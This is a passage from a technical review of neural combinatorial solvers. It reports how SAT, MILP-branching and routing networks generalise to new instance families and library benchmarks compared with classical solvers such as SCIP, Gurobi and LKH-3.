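| Random 3-SAT | 88–94% | 0.45 |
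| Community | 64–76% | 0.73 |
| Vertex cover | 56–66% | 0.50 |
| Dominating set | 55–65% | 0.49 |
| Clique | 49–57% | 0.47 |
| Colouring | 48–60% | 0.64 |
| Graph automorphism | 47–54% | 0.49 |

Accuracy depends far more on the test family than on the training subset. Every network scored at least 31 points higher on 3-SAT than any network did on clique formulas. Choosing the high or low half of a measure for training changed average accuracy over all outside families by at most 6.7 points for any of the three GNN designs, and repeated runs often varied by two to four points.

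Fu and colleagues find that solvers generally transfer better between structurally similar families, but no single measure predicts how well they transfer. Clique and 3-SAT formulas have almost the same modularity, yet accuracy is near chance on one and near 90% on the other. Fu and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on a combination of properties.

SR is also an unusually good family to train on. Networks trained on colouring formulas scored about 50% on other families, and those trained on popularity-similarity formulas mostly scored 53–57%. Li and colleagues, however, had found that training on popularity-similarity formulas transferred well when the task was finding solutions.

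### Hard random formulas and industrial ones

Most of these formulas are easy for classical solvers, so a neural solver's success on them is weak evidence of its ability. The 2026 benchmark by Skenderi and colleagues, whose colouring results favoured classical local search, also includes random 3-SAT and 4-SAT formulas close to the threshold beyond which most formulas have no solution. They trained NeuroSAT and a successor, QuerySAT, on formulas with up to 256 variables. In each round, QuerySAT proposes an assignment and receives its loss before proposing the next.

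As in the colouring tests, the first two columns give the share of solvable formulas in the training size range that each method solved. The limits, in clauses per variable, are estimates for very large formulas.

| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | 3-SAT limit | 4-SAT limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | at most 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
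| Focused local search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

Random formulas stop having solutions at about 4.27 clauses per variable for 3-SAT and 9.93 for 4-SAT. On 3-SAT, QuerySAT finds solutions up to the same clause density as simulated annealing, so tests on 3-SAT alone could reasonably suggest that the two are comparable. On 4-SAT, however, the neural solvers fall clearly behind. Skenderi and colleagues therefore argue that new solvers should be tested on 4-SAT, the harder problem.

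In these experiments, the number of message-passing rounds grew with the formula, to twice the number of variables. The results confirmed that NeuroSAT loses quality on larger formulas without this increase. Gamarnik's limit for GNNs of fixed depth doesn't apply to such solvers, so it can't explain their failures. The extra rounds take time. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, QuerySAT took 134 seconds on average, compared with 1.8 seconds for focused local search.

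QuerySAT also did badly on colouring problems translated into formulas, even after training on them. It coloured 63% of the colourable graphs with three colours and 39% with five, in each case about 30 percentage points less than the physics-inspired GNN, which works on the graph directly. These graphs had up to 256 nodes, compared with ten in NeuroSAT's colouring test, so the early success on encoded problems did not extend to larger graphs.

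There is very little evidence on how networks that work alone perform on industrial formulas. Some competition formulas have more than 10 million variables and clauses, far beyond what these networks can process. Fu and colleagues tested 12 small industrial formulas, on which their GIN networks scored between 57% and 86%. Each formula accounts for over eight percentage points, so the gap between the lowest and highest scores is only three or four formulas. Recent work on industrial formulas mostly uses networks inside classical solvers, as in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (2026), which includes formulas from ten years of solver competitions.

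### Small changes that keep the answer known

Tests on other families show that a network fails but rarely show why, because many properties of the formulas change at once. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Geisler, Sommer and colleagues start from instances a solver handles and search for small changes that make it fail. They allow only changes after which the correct answer is known without running a classical solver. The neural solvers they tested for satisfiability and the TSP generalised poorly even to these slightly changed instances.

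A formula can be changed in ways that keep its satisfiability known. An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable if someone adds a clause or deletes a literal from an existing one, since neither change can create a satisfying assignment. If a satisfying assignment is known, the formula stays satisfiable after any change that leaves at least one literal in every clause true under that assignment.

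In the TSP, one can add a city. Let $P$ and $Q$ be neighbours on the shortest tour, let $w$ be the distance between two cities, and let $Z$ be a new city. Inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ gives the new shortest tour if no other pair of cities $A,B$ offers a smaller detour:

$$w(P,Z)+w(Z,Q)-w(P,Q)\;\le\;w(A,Z)+w(Z,B)-w(A,B).$$

Any tour through all the cities visits $Z$ between some $A$ and $B$. Removing $Z$ leaves a tour of the old cities, which is at least as long as the old optimum, so the new tour is at least as long as the old optimum plus the detour. In the simplest case, the new city lies on the straight leg from $P$ to $Q$, so the detour is zero and the best tour keeps its shape and length. A solver that found the old optimum but now returns a longer tour has made a mistake, because adding the city did not lengthen the best tour.

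*ROCO*, a 2023 framework, applies a similar idea to both classical and learned solvers. It changes instances only in ways that cannot raise the optimal cost, so if the cost of the solver's solution rises, the tester can attribute the increase to the solver without knowing the optimum.

In many areas of machine learning, training a network to withstand small changes to its inputs makes it less accurate on ordinary data. Geisler and colleagues argue that a sufficiently expressive neural solver need not face this trade-off. This is consistent with how they construct their changes, since a perfect solver would be right both before and after each one. However, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time network can solve every formula correctly, so "sufficiently expressive" may mean impractically large.

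Solvers of practical size may still get worse on ordinary instances as they become more robust. *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods* (2024) found that this can happen to routing solvers under plain adversarial training, which adds instances chosen to defeat the solver. To address this, it proposes training several models together, with another network that assigns the training instances among them.

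### From nearby failures to distant families

Failures near the training data are relevant to distant families because a series of small changes connects the two. Any unsatisfiable formula can be turned into any other by adding the second formula's clauses one at a time and then deleting the first formula's clauses one at a time. Every formula along the way contains all the clauses of one original or the other, so it is unsatisfiable. The same procedure keeps every formula satisfiable if the two originals share a satisfying assignment. If a network labels the first formula correctly and the second wrongly, its answer must change at some step, even though that step changes only one clause and leaves the correct answer the same.

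Therefore, whenever the network fails to transfer a label along such a path, it also fails at some small change on the path. If it fails even close to its training data, where it had the most guidance, it is probably relying on features that only correlate with the right answer in the training family. A distant family is likely to break those correlations too.

Attacks provide evidence about whether a network generalises, but they don't prove it either way. An attack searches for the worst case, which a new family may seldom contain. GIN networks trained on SR formulas still label about nine in ten random 3-SAT formulas correctly. A network that withstands every attack near its training data can also still change its answer on formulas further from that data.

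An experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how much a change of this kind can matter, although they did not design it as an attack. Modern exact solvers add "learned clauses" to a formula as they search. These follow logically from the original clauses, so they never change whether the formula is satisfiable. Fu and colleagues added them to the SR training formulas, which increased the number of clauses by about 16%. The NeuroSAT network trained on these formulas scored 99.9% on random 3-SAT formulas with learned clauses and 50.0% on those without. On popularity-similarity formulas, it scored 99.6% and 51.1%.

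The network had apparently learned to infer from the added clauses whether each formula was satisfiable. The clauses came from a CaDiCaL run that had already solved the formula, and those from a proof of unsatisfiability lead towards an explicit contradiction.

### What a correct label shows

Label accuracy can greatly overstate how much a network can solve. NeuroSAT correctly labelled 99.6% of medium community test formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Half of the formulas were satisfiable, so it must have labelled at least 99.1% of those correctly. A separate network, trained to find solutions, solved only 70.8% of the satisfiable formulas.

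The label "unsatisfiable" also comes without a proof that a user can check. Engineers need such a proof when they use satisfiability solvers to verify hardware, where "unsatisfiable" often means that a design has no fault of a certain kind. NeuroSAT's "unsatisfiable" is closer to "no solution found yet", since the network never reaches high confidence in that answer however long it runs. Skenderi and colleagues score only assignments, for the related reason that some earlier networks had labelled graphs as colourable with fewer colours than they need.

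A network can also score well by detecting patterns that the generator puts only in unsatisfiable formulas. Selsam and colleagues deliberately trained NeuroSAT's architecture on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of three small contradictions, each with three to nine clauses. The network reached 100% accuracy by recognising those contradictions. They did not expect it to transfer to other contradictions and saw no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove unsatisfiability.

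Similar patterns can arise when developers want to label formulas with little compute. In *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) generate labelled formulas without a solver, which takes 7 milliseconds instead of 525 for a pair of 200-variable formulas. They match the clause lengths and other statistics of a target family. For satisfiable formulas, they use the familiar method of choosing the assignment first. For unsatisfiable ones, they choose a few variables, add every possible clause on them, and then fill in the rest of the formula. Three variables give eight such clauses, and any assignment violates exactly one of them.

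In an ordinary random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, the chance of finding eight such clauses together is below one in $10^{20}$. A short program could label all the generated formulas correctly by looking for them, so a network need not learn anything about satisfiability to fit the labels. This is an example of the bias that Yehuda and colleagues proved for efficient labelled samplers. Gal and colleagues use the generated formulas to supplement solver-labelled ones, which reduces the risk because the shortcut fails on the solver-labelled formulas.

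Choosing the assignment first can also make the generated formulas recognisable. If every three-literal clause is drawn at random from those the chosen assignment satisfies, each variable appears with its correct sign in 4/7 of its occurrences on average, instead of half. Counting signs is then enough to tell a large formula of this kind from an ordinary random one. Gal and colleagues can reduce this bias by matching the number of literals in each clause that are true under the chosen assignment to the target family. But every unsatisfiable formula they generate from three-literal clauses still contains the eight-clause contradiction.

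## Experiments on networks that guide exact solvers

A classical exact solver gives a proof when it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, but a network that predicts this label does not. Some hybrid solvers therefore keep the classical search and its proof, and use a network for only one decision during the search, usually which variable to split on next.

### Why a bad choice costs time but not correctness

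Branch-and-bound solves an integer program by repeatedly splitting it in two on a variable that is fractional in the solution of the linear relaxation. The split loses no integer solution, whichever variable is picked. A network that picks the variables may pick badly on an unfamiliar instance family, and the solver may then run out of time before it finishes the search. Its best solution so far and its bound on the optimum are still valid.

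Most learned branchers imitate strong branching. For every candidate variable $j$, this rule solves both branches without the whole-number requirement and computes the score

$$s_j=\max\{z_j^--z,\epsilon\}\times\max\{z_j^+-z,\epsilon\}.$$

Here $z$ is the bound before the split, $z_j^-$ and $z_j^+$ are the bounds in the two branches, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number such as $10^{-6}$. If $z=100$, a variable whose branches have bounds of 104 and 103 scores 12. One with bounds of 110 and 100 scores almost nothing, because one branch did not improve the bound. Scoring 200 candidates takes 400 extra calculations per split. To save time, SCIP, the open-source solver in most of these experiments, by default uses strong branching only until it has enough history on a variable. It then relies on pseudocosts, which are averages of the variable's past gains.

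### One family at a time

Gasse and colleagues trained a separate network for each of four synthetic families. The network passes information once from the variables to the constraints they appear in and once back, then scores the variables. Each training set contained 100,000 strong-branching decisions from small instances. The test instances were as small as those in training, or up to three or four times larger. These are average solving times in seconds, first for SCIP's default rule and then for the network, with a limit of one hour:

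| Family | Training size | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 9.0 / 6.6 | 60 / 42 | 1,677 / 1,490 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 2.7 / 1.9 | 17 / 10 | 136 / 114 |
| Facility location | 26.6 / 22.1 | 156 / 121 | 632 / 563 |
| Independent set | 8.8 / 6.4 | 111 / 193 | 2,046 / 2,024 |

In the first three families, the network was faster at every size, but its advantage was smallest on the large instances. The time limit shrinks some of these differences, since runs that time out count as one hour for both methods. It can't explain the smaller advantage on large auctions, where every run finished and the network's time saving fell from 41% on medium instances to 16% on large ones. On independent set, the network solved 82 of 100 medium runs and 29 of 100 large ones, while the default rule solved 100 and 42.

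Tree sizes followed a similar pattern. On large set-covering instances, the network's trees had about 30,000 nodes and the default rule's about 47,000. But on medium independent-set instances, the network's trees were two and a half times as large as the default rule's. Gasse and colleagues also found that performance dropped on even larger instances and recovered when the network was trained on medium ones.

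Summing messages worked better than averaging them on large set-covering instances, the opposite of what Joshi and colleagues found for the TSP. Gasse and colleagues argue that a network that averages cannot count the constraints a variable appears in, which matters for branching.

### Whether the time savings survive

A brancher runs at every split, so a network that makes better choices can still be slower overall. Gasse and colleagues found that larger networks built slightly smaller trees but took longer to solve the instances. Two groups later re-tested their design with newer software, in Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026), in *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, and Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Branch*. The average times on the hardest set-covering instances, in seconds, were:

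| Study | SCIP default | Network on GPU | Network on CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasse and colleagues | 1,677 | 1,490 | – |
| Bayramoğlu and colleagues | 1,281 | 1,515 | 3,250 |
| Hou and colleagues | 983 | 847 | 1,833 |

Without a GPU, the network is far slower than the default rule. With a GPU, it is 14% faster in one re-test and 18% slower in the other, so the result depends on the hardware and software. In the tests by Bayramoğlu and colleagues, the network on a GPU beat the default rule on small and medium instances in all four families. On large instances, it beat the default rule only on auctions. It also used 5 to 15 times as much memory as SCIP.

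Much smaller models did better. Bayramoğlu and colleagues fitted a regression model on features of each variable and products of those features. It had fewer than 4% as many parameters as the network, which had 64,000. It imitated strong branching less accurately than the network, but on large set-covering instances it took 1,196 seconds on a CPU, 7% less than the default rule. Hou and colleagues had a language model write short scoring programs, often with fewer than ten parameters, and tuned them by running the solver. Their program took 953 seconds, 3% less than the default.

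Bayramoğlu and colleagues also trained one version of the regression models on small instances and another on instances of the test size, so the effect of transfer to larger instances can be measured. On large instances from three families, the two versions' solving times differed by less than 7%. On independent set, the version trained on small graphs took 974 seconds and the one trained on large graphs took 500, although the second had only a tenth as much training data. Training on small instances therefore made little difference to solving time in most of these families, and the network's poor times on large instances are due in large part to the time it takes to run.

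### From random formulas to graph colouring

Exact satisfiability solvers also choose variables, but search differently. They assign a value to a variable and work out which other values follow. On reaching a contradiction, they add a learned clause that rules out the combination of assignments that caused it, then backtrack. The usual rule for choosing variables, VSIDS, favours those involved in recent contradictions, so it has little information at the start of the search.

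Kurin, Whiteson and colleagues (2019) presented Graph-Q-SAT in *Can Q-Learning with Graph Networks Learn a Generalizable Branching Heuristic*. It replaces VSIDS for the early decisions in MiniSat, a compact classical solver. They trained a GNN by reinforcement learning on satisfiable random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables, with a small penalty for every decision. The solver stays complete, meaning that it always finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists.

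Graph-Q-SAT is evaluated by dividing the number of decisions MiniSat needs on a formula by the number Graph-Q-SAT needs, and taking the median over the test formulas. A ratio of 2 means that the network halved the number of decisions, and a ratio below 1 means that it made the search longer. On satisfiable random formulas with 250 variables the ratio was almost 4, so the network transferred well to larger formulas from its own family. The gain was smaller on unsatisfiable formulas of that size, where the ratio was between 1.3 and 1.6.

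Kurin and colleagues then tested the same weights on formulas that encode graph colouring:

| Variables | Average ratio | Range over five training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.51 | 1.25–1.65 |
| 150 | 1.36 | 0.47–1.80 |
| 225 | 1.40 | 0.31–2.06 |
| 300 | 1.44 | 0.31–2.38 |
| 375 | 1.02 | 0.32–1.87 |
| 450 | 0.76 | 0.37–1.40 |
| 525 | 0.67 | 0.44–1.36 |
| 600 | 0.67 | 0.54–0.87 |

The average ratio is above 1 at five of the eight sizes, though the two solvers are nearly tied at 375 variables. The variation between training runs matters more than this count. At 150 to 375 variables, some runs produced a network that helped and others produced one that at least doubled the number of decisions. At 600 variables, all five networks made the search longer. A network trained on colouring formulas with 225 variables had a ratio of 1.70 at 600 variables, so improvement was still possible at this size.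 The transferred network could handle either a larger size or a new family, but not both at once, much as in the routing tests by Luo and colleagues.

Fewer decisions save time only if they outweigh the cost of running the network. If MiniSat needs $T$ decisions, each taking time $P$ to work through, and the network reduces them by a factor $S$ using $K$ calls of time $I$, the hybrid is faster when

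$$K\,I<\Big(T-\frac{T}{S}\Big)P.$$

MiniSat needs a median of 38 decisions on the random formulas with 50 variables and 62,192 on those with 250. Halving 38 decisions saves almost no time, but halving 62,192 can easily save more time than a few network calls take. Kurin and colleagues measured shorter running times on the 250-variable random formulas when they used the network for only the first ten decisions. *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* reports a similar break-even point for a network that ranks the variables before CaDiCaL starts. On random 3-SAT, running that network on a CPU saves time overall above roughly 150 variables.

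### Mixed problems from public libraries

Developers usually test learned branchers on larger instances rather than on instances with a different structure (*A Distance Metric for Mixed Integer Programming Instances*, 2025). MIPLIB, a public library of integer programs from many applications, offers a harder test. In *Parameterizing Branch-and-Bound Search Trees to Learn Branching Policies*, Zarpellon, Jo and colleagues (2020) chose 27 very different problems from MIPLIB and similar collections, trained on 19 and tested on the other 8.

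Their network, TreeGate, takes as input each candidate variable's role in the search so far and the state of the search tree, such as its growth rate and the current bounds, but not the constraints. Zarpellon and colleagues reasoned that these search quantities, unlike constraint patterns, have the same meaning in every problem. They trained TreeGate to imitate SCIP's default rule, and trained the network of Gasse and colleagues on the same problems. The table shows the average number of nodes in the search trees.

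| Branching rule | 19 training problems | 8 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| SCIP default | 182 | 713 |
| SCIP default, "fair" count | 558 | 1,277 |
| TreeGate | 760 | 2,239 |
| Pseudocosts only | 884 | 4,674 |
| Network of Gasse and colleagues | 1,391 | 33,714 |
| Random choice | 2,516 | 61,828 |

The fair node count corrects for a side effect of strong branching. When SCIP tries a branch and finds it infeasible, it uses that fact to shrink the problem, which removes nodes that the solver would have to process if a network chose the branches.

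TreeGate's trees were 1.4 times the default rule's fair count on the training problems and 1.8 times on the test problems. Most of its ability therefore carried over, but it did worse than the default rule on both sets. The other network's trees were 2.5 times the fair count on the training problems and 26 times on the test problems. These figures understate the difference because some of its runs hit the one-hour limit.

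The comparison does not clearly show that reading constraints prevents transfer. Gasse and colleagues' network matched strong branching, the rule it was trained to imitate, on only 19% of decisions in validation runs on the training problems, so it had failed to learn even those. Zarpellon and colleagues also had to shrink the network's training batches because it ran out of memory. On one test problem, the network still built a smaller tree than any other rule, including SCIP's default.

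More training data of the same sort has not been enough for networks to match the default rule. Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2025), in *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained a network by reinforcement learning on 25 library problems and tested it on 66 others. On the easier half of the test set, the network built smaller trees than TreeGate on 73% of problems, but smaller trees than SCIP's default on only 18%. On the harder half, it closed the gap between the best solution and the bound faster than the default on 47% of problems.

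### Training on a thousand classes

Li, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Foundation Models for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, tried to widen the training data instead of changing the inputs. Their system, MILP-Evolve, starts from programs that generate eight standard classes of problem. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites these programs repeatedly by adding constraints, merging two classes or inventing new ones. Li and colleagues kept the classes whose instances had solutions and took a reasonable time to solve, which left more than a thousand. They trained one GNN to imitate strong branching on about 70% of the classes and tested it, with frozen weights, on classes it had not seen:

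| Training data | Time saved against SCIP's default | Same, ignoring network time | Solved within 200 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight standard classes | −30.7% | −16.6% | 49.6% |
| The same classes with more varied parameters | −3.7% | 5.9% | 64.5% |
| MILP-Evolve classes | 15.5% | 21.0% | 70.9% |

The network trained on the standard classes slowed the solver on unfamiliar problems even when the network's own running time was excluded, so it was making poor choices. Varying the parameters of those classes during training recovered much of the lost speed, and adding new classes made the solver faster than it was without the network. When Li and colleagues spread a fixed number of training instances over more classes, imitation accuracy rose, so the variety itself helped.

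The 15.5% saving overstates how useful the network would be, because it covers only instances that the network solved in time. This leaves out 29% of the test set, including any instances there that the default rule could solve. The test classes also descend from the same eight starting classes as the training classes. Li and colleagues built a separate test from six new starting classes, but they trained the network further on some of the resulting classes before testing it. Its top choice then matched strong branching on 30.7% of decisions, barely more than the 28.9% for a network trained from scratch.

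MILP-Evolve did not test branching on MIPLIB, because only 13 MIPLIB instances took between 20 and 300 seconds to solve. Its evidence on branching therefore covers machine-written problems. The mixed-library tests by Zarpellon and Ben Mhamed do not measure whether their networks save time in a full solver.

### What the experiments switch off

The "default" SCIP in these tests is rarely configured as a user would run it. Gasse and colleagues allowed cutting planes only at the start of the search. Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions but no whole-number ones, and adding them later would change the graph that the network takes as input. Li and colleagues switched off cutting planes altogether, along with presolve, which simplifies a problem before the search starts. Zarpellon and Ben Mhamed disabled the heuristics that look for good solutions and gave the solver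 the optimal value in advance.

These settings isolate the effect of branching, which is reasonable for research. But a complete solver has other ways to shrink the tree and spends part of its time on work that branching does not affect, so a brancher that saves 15% in a stripped-down solver may save less in the full one. Ben Mhamed and colleagues list tests with all solver features enabled as future work.

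More powerful networks do not solve the problem of computing time and memory. *Branching Strategies Based on Subgraph GNNs* (2025) proves that a richer type of GNN can approximate strong branching in cases where simpler ones cannot. On real instances, the richer GNN often ran out of memory or led to slower solving than the simpler networks did.

### Predicting values instead of guiding the search

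Some hybrids have a network predict a solution, then fix the variables it is most confident about, which leaves the solver a smaller problem. This loses the solver's guarantee of finding an optimal solution to the original problem. If the network fixes $x_7=1$ and every optimal solution has $x_7=0$, the solver will either return a suboptimal solution or find that the reduced problem has no solution. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 100 fixed variables are all right is 37%. Under distribution shift, the network may also be confident in its wrong predictions.

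Developers nevertheless test transfer more boldly here, because good solutions without a proof are often enough. *RoME* (2025) trains one model on 720 instances from three families and applies it with frozen weights to two other families and to MIPLIB. *A General Neural Backbone for Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization via Dual Attention* (2026) trains on synthetic families and predicts the yes/no variables of 215 MIPLIB instances, where its attention-based model does significantly better than a GNN. That test measures only prediction quality, not whether a solver using the predictions would run faster or find better solutions.

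The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the solver uses it. *FORGE* (2025) pre-trains one model on 2,850 library instances and fine-tunes it for two uses. In one, the model suggests variable values as hints, which the solver can ignore, so a bad hint only wastes time. In the other, the model predicts how far the optimum lies from the initial bound, and the solver adds the resulting bound as a constraint, which cuts off the true optimum if it is too tight.

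## Tests on public instance libraries against classical solvers

Public libraries collect instances from many sources, usually with the best known solution to each. TSPLib covers the TSP and CVRPLib the CVRP, and the DIMACS challenges, a series of algorithm competitions, have produced similar collections for other problems. Tests on these libraries give a network trained on random instances both new sizes and new structure, and compare it with classical solvers that researchers have developed over decades.

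### FrontierCO

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests solvers on eight problems, including the TSP, the CVRP, independent set, facility location and Steiner tree, using instances from competitions and public libraries. Each problem has an easy set, whose instances were once difficult but can now be handled by modern solvers, and a hard set, whose instances are still open or need a great deal of computation. The largest TSP instance has 10 million cities, and the largest independent-set graph has 8 million nodes. The benchmark includes synthetic training instances so that all networks learn from the same data, and every solver gets one CPU core, one GPU and one hour per instance.

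One study compared 16 learning-based solvers with the best classical ones. The classical solvers did better overall, and their lead grew on larger and structurally harder instances, although learned methods won in some cases. Hardware can't explain the classical lead, because the test setup favoured the neural solvers. LKH-3 doesn't use the GPU, and Gurobi, which normally runs on many cores, was limited to one.

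### What LEHD's 77% consists of

The autoregressive solver LEHD had a published gap of 0.72% on the TSP, but in FrontierCO its average primal gap was 10% on the easy set and 77% on the hard set.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*, trained LEHD on one million uniform 100-city maps and measured the 0.72% gap on uniform maps of 1,000 cities. The published test was already zero-shot at ten times the training size, so the explanation can't be that the test and training maps were the same size. The 0.72% also relied on 1,000 rounds of random reconstruction, without which the gap was 3.17%.

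Luo and colleagues also tested the same network on 70 TSPLib instances, and the results give an early sign of the trouble:

| Cities | Instances | Greedy gap | Gap after 1,000 rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 6 | 0.98% | 0.48% |
| 100–200 | 21 | 2.34% | 0.16% |
| 200–500 | 15 | 2.74% | 0.20% |
| 500–1,000 | 6 | 4.05% | 1.31% |
| Over 1,000 | 22 | 11.27% | 4.09% |

The average over all 70 instances after search is 1.53%, which looks reassuring mainly because 48 of them have fewer than 1,000 cities.

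The easy-set result is roughly in line with other library tests. An average primal gap of 10% corresponds to an average optimality gap of at least 11%. When Ba and colleagues ran LEHD with the same search on 109 library maps of 1,000 to 10,000 cities, its gap was 10.9%. Their maps are more varied than TSPLib alone. Of the 228 TSP instances in their full test, 98 are chip layouts, 81 come from TSPLib, 27 are country maps and 22 are clustered maps from a DIMACS challenge.

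LEHD's average primal gap of 77% on the hard set combines the effects of distribution shift, extreme size and runs that returned no tour, which count as a gap of 100%. The missing tours probably account for most of it. A finished tour with a gap of 77% would be more than four times as long as the best known one. The nearest-neighbour rule stays about 25% above the best known length on library maps of up to 100,000 cities, so a network that finishes its tours is unlikely to average close to 77%. If LEHD's finished tours on the hard set were as good as those on the easy set, about 74% of the hard instances would have to lack a tour. If the finished tours had a much worse gap of 33%, the share would still be about two-thirds.

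Ba and colleagues' results support this interpretation. On 50 library maps with 10,000 to 100,000 cities, LEHD solved 11 with greedy decoding and 9 with search. They count a run as failed if it exhausts the GPU's memory, takes more than ten hours or returns a tour more than twice the best known length. LEHD compares all remaining cities with one another at every step. For 10 million cities, a single layer would compute $10^{14}$ attention weights, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each, and LEHD would need millions of such steps to finish the tour. It could not do this in an hour, however well its learned rule generalised.

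So the 77% is weak evidence about whether LEHD's learned rule transfers. A better test uses solvers that finish every instance and compares library maps with uniform maps of similar size. Ba and colleagues' data allow this comparison for three networks. The table's middle columns bracket the size range of the 109 library maps in the last column, and every method in the table solved all 109.

| Method | Uniform, 1,000 cities | Uniform, 10,000 cities | Library, 1,000–10,000 cities |
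|---|---|---|---|
| L2R, greedy | 4.49% | 4.82% | 9.22% |
| L2C-Insert, greedy | 4.76% | 7.76% | 18.12% |
| DRHG, 1,000 rounds of search | 0.42% | 1.80% | 1.46% |
| Random insertion | 13.10% | 13.97% | 15.32% |

L2R's gap roughly doubles on library maps, and L2C-Insert's rises by at least ten points. Size can't be responsible, because the two networks do much better on uniform maps at both ends of the size range. Random insertion, which involves no training, does only one or two points worse on the library maps. Most of the increase in the networks' gaps therefore comes from the change of layout.

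DRHG, which repeatedly removes and rebuilds parts of a tour, shows no such loss, since its gap on the library maps lies between its gaps on the two sets of uniform random maps. But it took about 48 minutes per library map on average, while LKH-3 took 10 minutes and came within 0.01% of the best known tours. On the 50 maps with more than 10,000 cities, DRHG's gap grows to 4.46% and LKH-3's is 0.08%.

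### How much the network adds

A neural solver can lose to LKH-3 and still contain a useful network. Feng and colleagues checked this by comparing two solvers with the classical procedures they build on. DIFUSCO finishes its tours with 2-opt, and the learned brancher makes splitting decisions inside SCIP. The average primal gaps were:

| Problem | Classical procedure alone | With the network | Best classical solver |
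|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 2-opt: 20.09% | DIFUSCO: 4.19% | LKH-3: 0.03% |
| Facility location | SCIP: 6.50% | Learned brancher: 3.22% | Gurobi: 0.00% |

Both networks helped, but the 2-opt baseline is surprisingly weak, so the 16-point improvement on the TSP probably overstates DIFUSCO's contribution. A primal gap of 20% means tours about 25% too long. Random insertion without local search averages 14% across Ba and colleagues' library maps, and at most 17% in any size range. 2-opt only accepts changes that shorten a tour, so running it after random insertion can't make the tours longer. The network would have added less to a baseline that started from better tours, though 4.19% would still be well below the gap for random insertion.

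On facility location, the learned brancher's gap after an hour is half of SCIP's. This is one of the better results for learned branching, because the instances come from outside the training data and the hour includes the network's running time. Gurobi still does better, so someone with a licence for it has no reason to use the learned brancher. Gurobi also branches by hand-written rules, so its lead shows how much the rest of a solver matters.

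### The Steiner tree experiment

The Steiner tree problem is to connect a given set of nodes by the shortest network of edges, which may pass through other nodes. Feng and colleagues found that a GNN could learn to solve Euclidean instances, where nodes are points and edge lengths are the distances between them, but not the other kinds. In their ICLR slides, they conclude that neural solvers often fail to capture global constraints, rely on local patterns instead, and do much worse when those patterns are absent.

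The observation matters, but I would not read it as a limit of GNNs in general.

 

One possible cause is symmetry. An example is a cube graph with edges of length 1, whose terminals are the four corners with an even number of ones in their coordinates. Each of the other four corners has three terminals as neighbours, so a GNN whose only node input is whether each node is a terminal must give all four the same score. The best tree uses exactly two of them, but the equal scores don't indicate that the decoder should stop at two. A solver that picks one node, updates its scores and picks again avoids this problem, because any two of the four will do. Attaching random numbers to the nodes also breaks the tie. The obstacle applies to networks that score everything at once from identical inputs, and heatmap solvers face the same one on a ring of four nodes.

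Distance is another candidate. In a Euclidean instance, the coordinates show which terminals are close together. In a general graph, a network must compute this by passing messages along paths, and a GNN with few layers can't pass them far enough. Fixing this requires more rounds of message passing, but not necessarily a different kind of network. A classical method computes the shortest paths between all terminals and joins the terminals by the shortest tree made of such paths, which is never more than twice the optimal length. Its main step is the shortest-path computation, which Nerem and colleagues showed a GNN can learn and extrapolate.

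Networks also learn useful rules on other graphs without coordinates. LwD found near-optimal independent sets in several graph collections after training on one, and NeuroSAT found satisfying assignments using only the links between literals and clauses. The Steiner result is therefore evidence about a particular network and training setup, but it is still a reason not to assume that success on Euclidean instances carries over to others.

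### Where the library tests agree

Research groups mostly get similar results when they test the same solver, with the same trained weights, on the same library instances. On CVRPLib's Set X, which has 100 instances with 100 to 1,000 customers, LEHD's gap after search was 3.51% in tests by Luo and colleagues and 3.58% in tests by Ba and colleagues, who place one instance in a larger size group.

The two groups disagree about BQ, a rival of LEHD. Luo and colleagues trained their own copy of BQ, while Ba and colleagues used weights that its developers had released:

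| Test, greedy decoding | BQ, retrained by Luo and colleagues | BQ, released weights | LEHD, Luo and colleagues | LEHD, Ba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform TSP, 1,000 cities | 3.97% | 2.29% | 3.17% | 3.12% |
| CVRPLib, Set X | 12.53% | 8.87% | 12.52% | 11.25% |

LEHD beats the retrained BQ on the uniform maps but loses to the released version. On Set X, the two solvers tie in one study and BQ leads in the other. Such discrepancies can arise without bad faith, because researchers know their own method best and usually spend less effort on a competitor's. Feng and colleagues therefore give all solvers the same training data and resources.

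Counting failures can also reverse a ranking. In Ba and colleagues' test on library maps of 1,000 to 10,000 cities, the average gap excluding failures was 19.0% for BQ and 20.1% for LEHD, but BQ failed on 17 of the 109 maps and LEHD on only 3. If each failure counts as a 100% gap, the averages become 31.7% for BQ and 22.3% for LEHD.

How good a neural solver looks also depends on which classical solver it is compared with. Luo and colleagues describe LEHD as the first purely learned solver to outperform LKH-3 on the CVRP with 200 and 500 customers. The claim is true, but in the same table LEHD's solutions are about 0.8% and 1.5% worse than those of HGS at the two sizes. On Set X, whose computer-generated instances vary in depot position, customer layout, demand and route length, its solutions are 3.5% worse than the best known.

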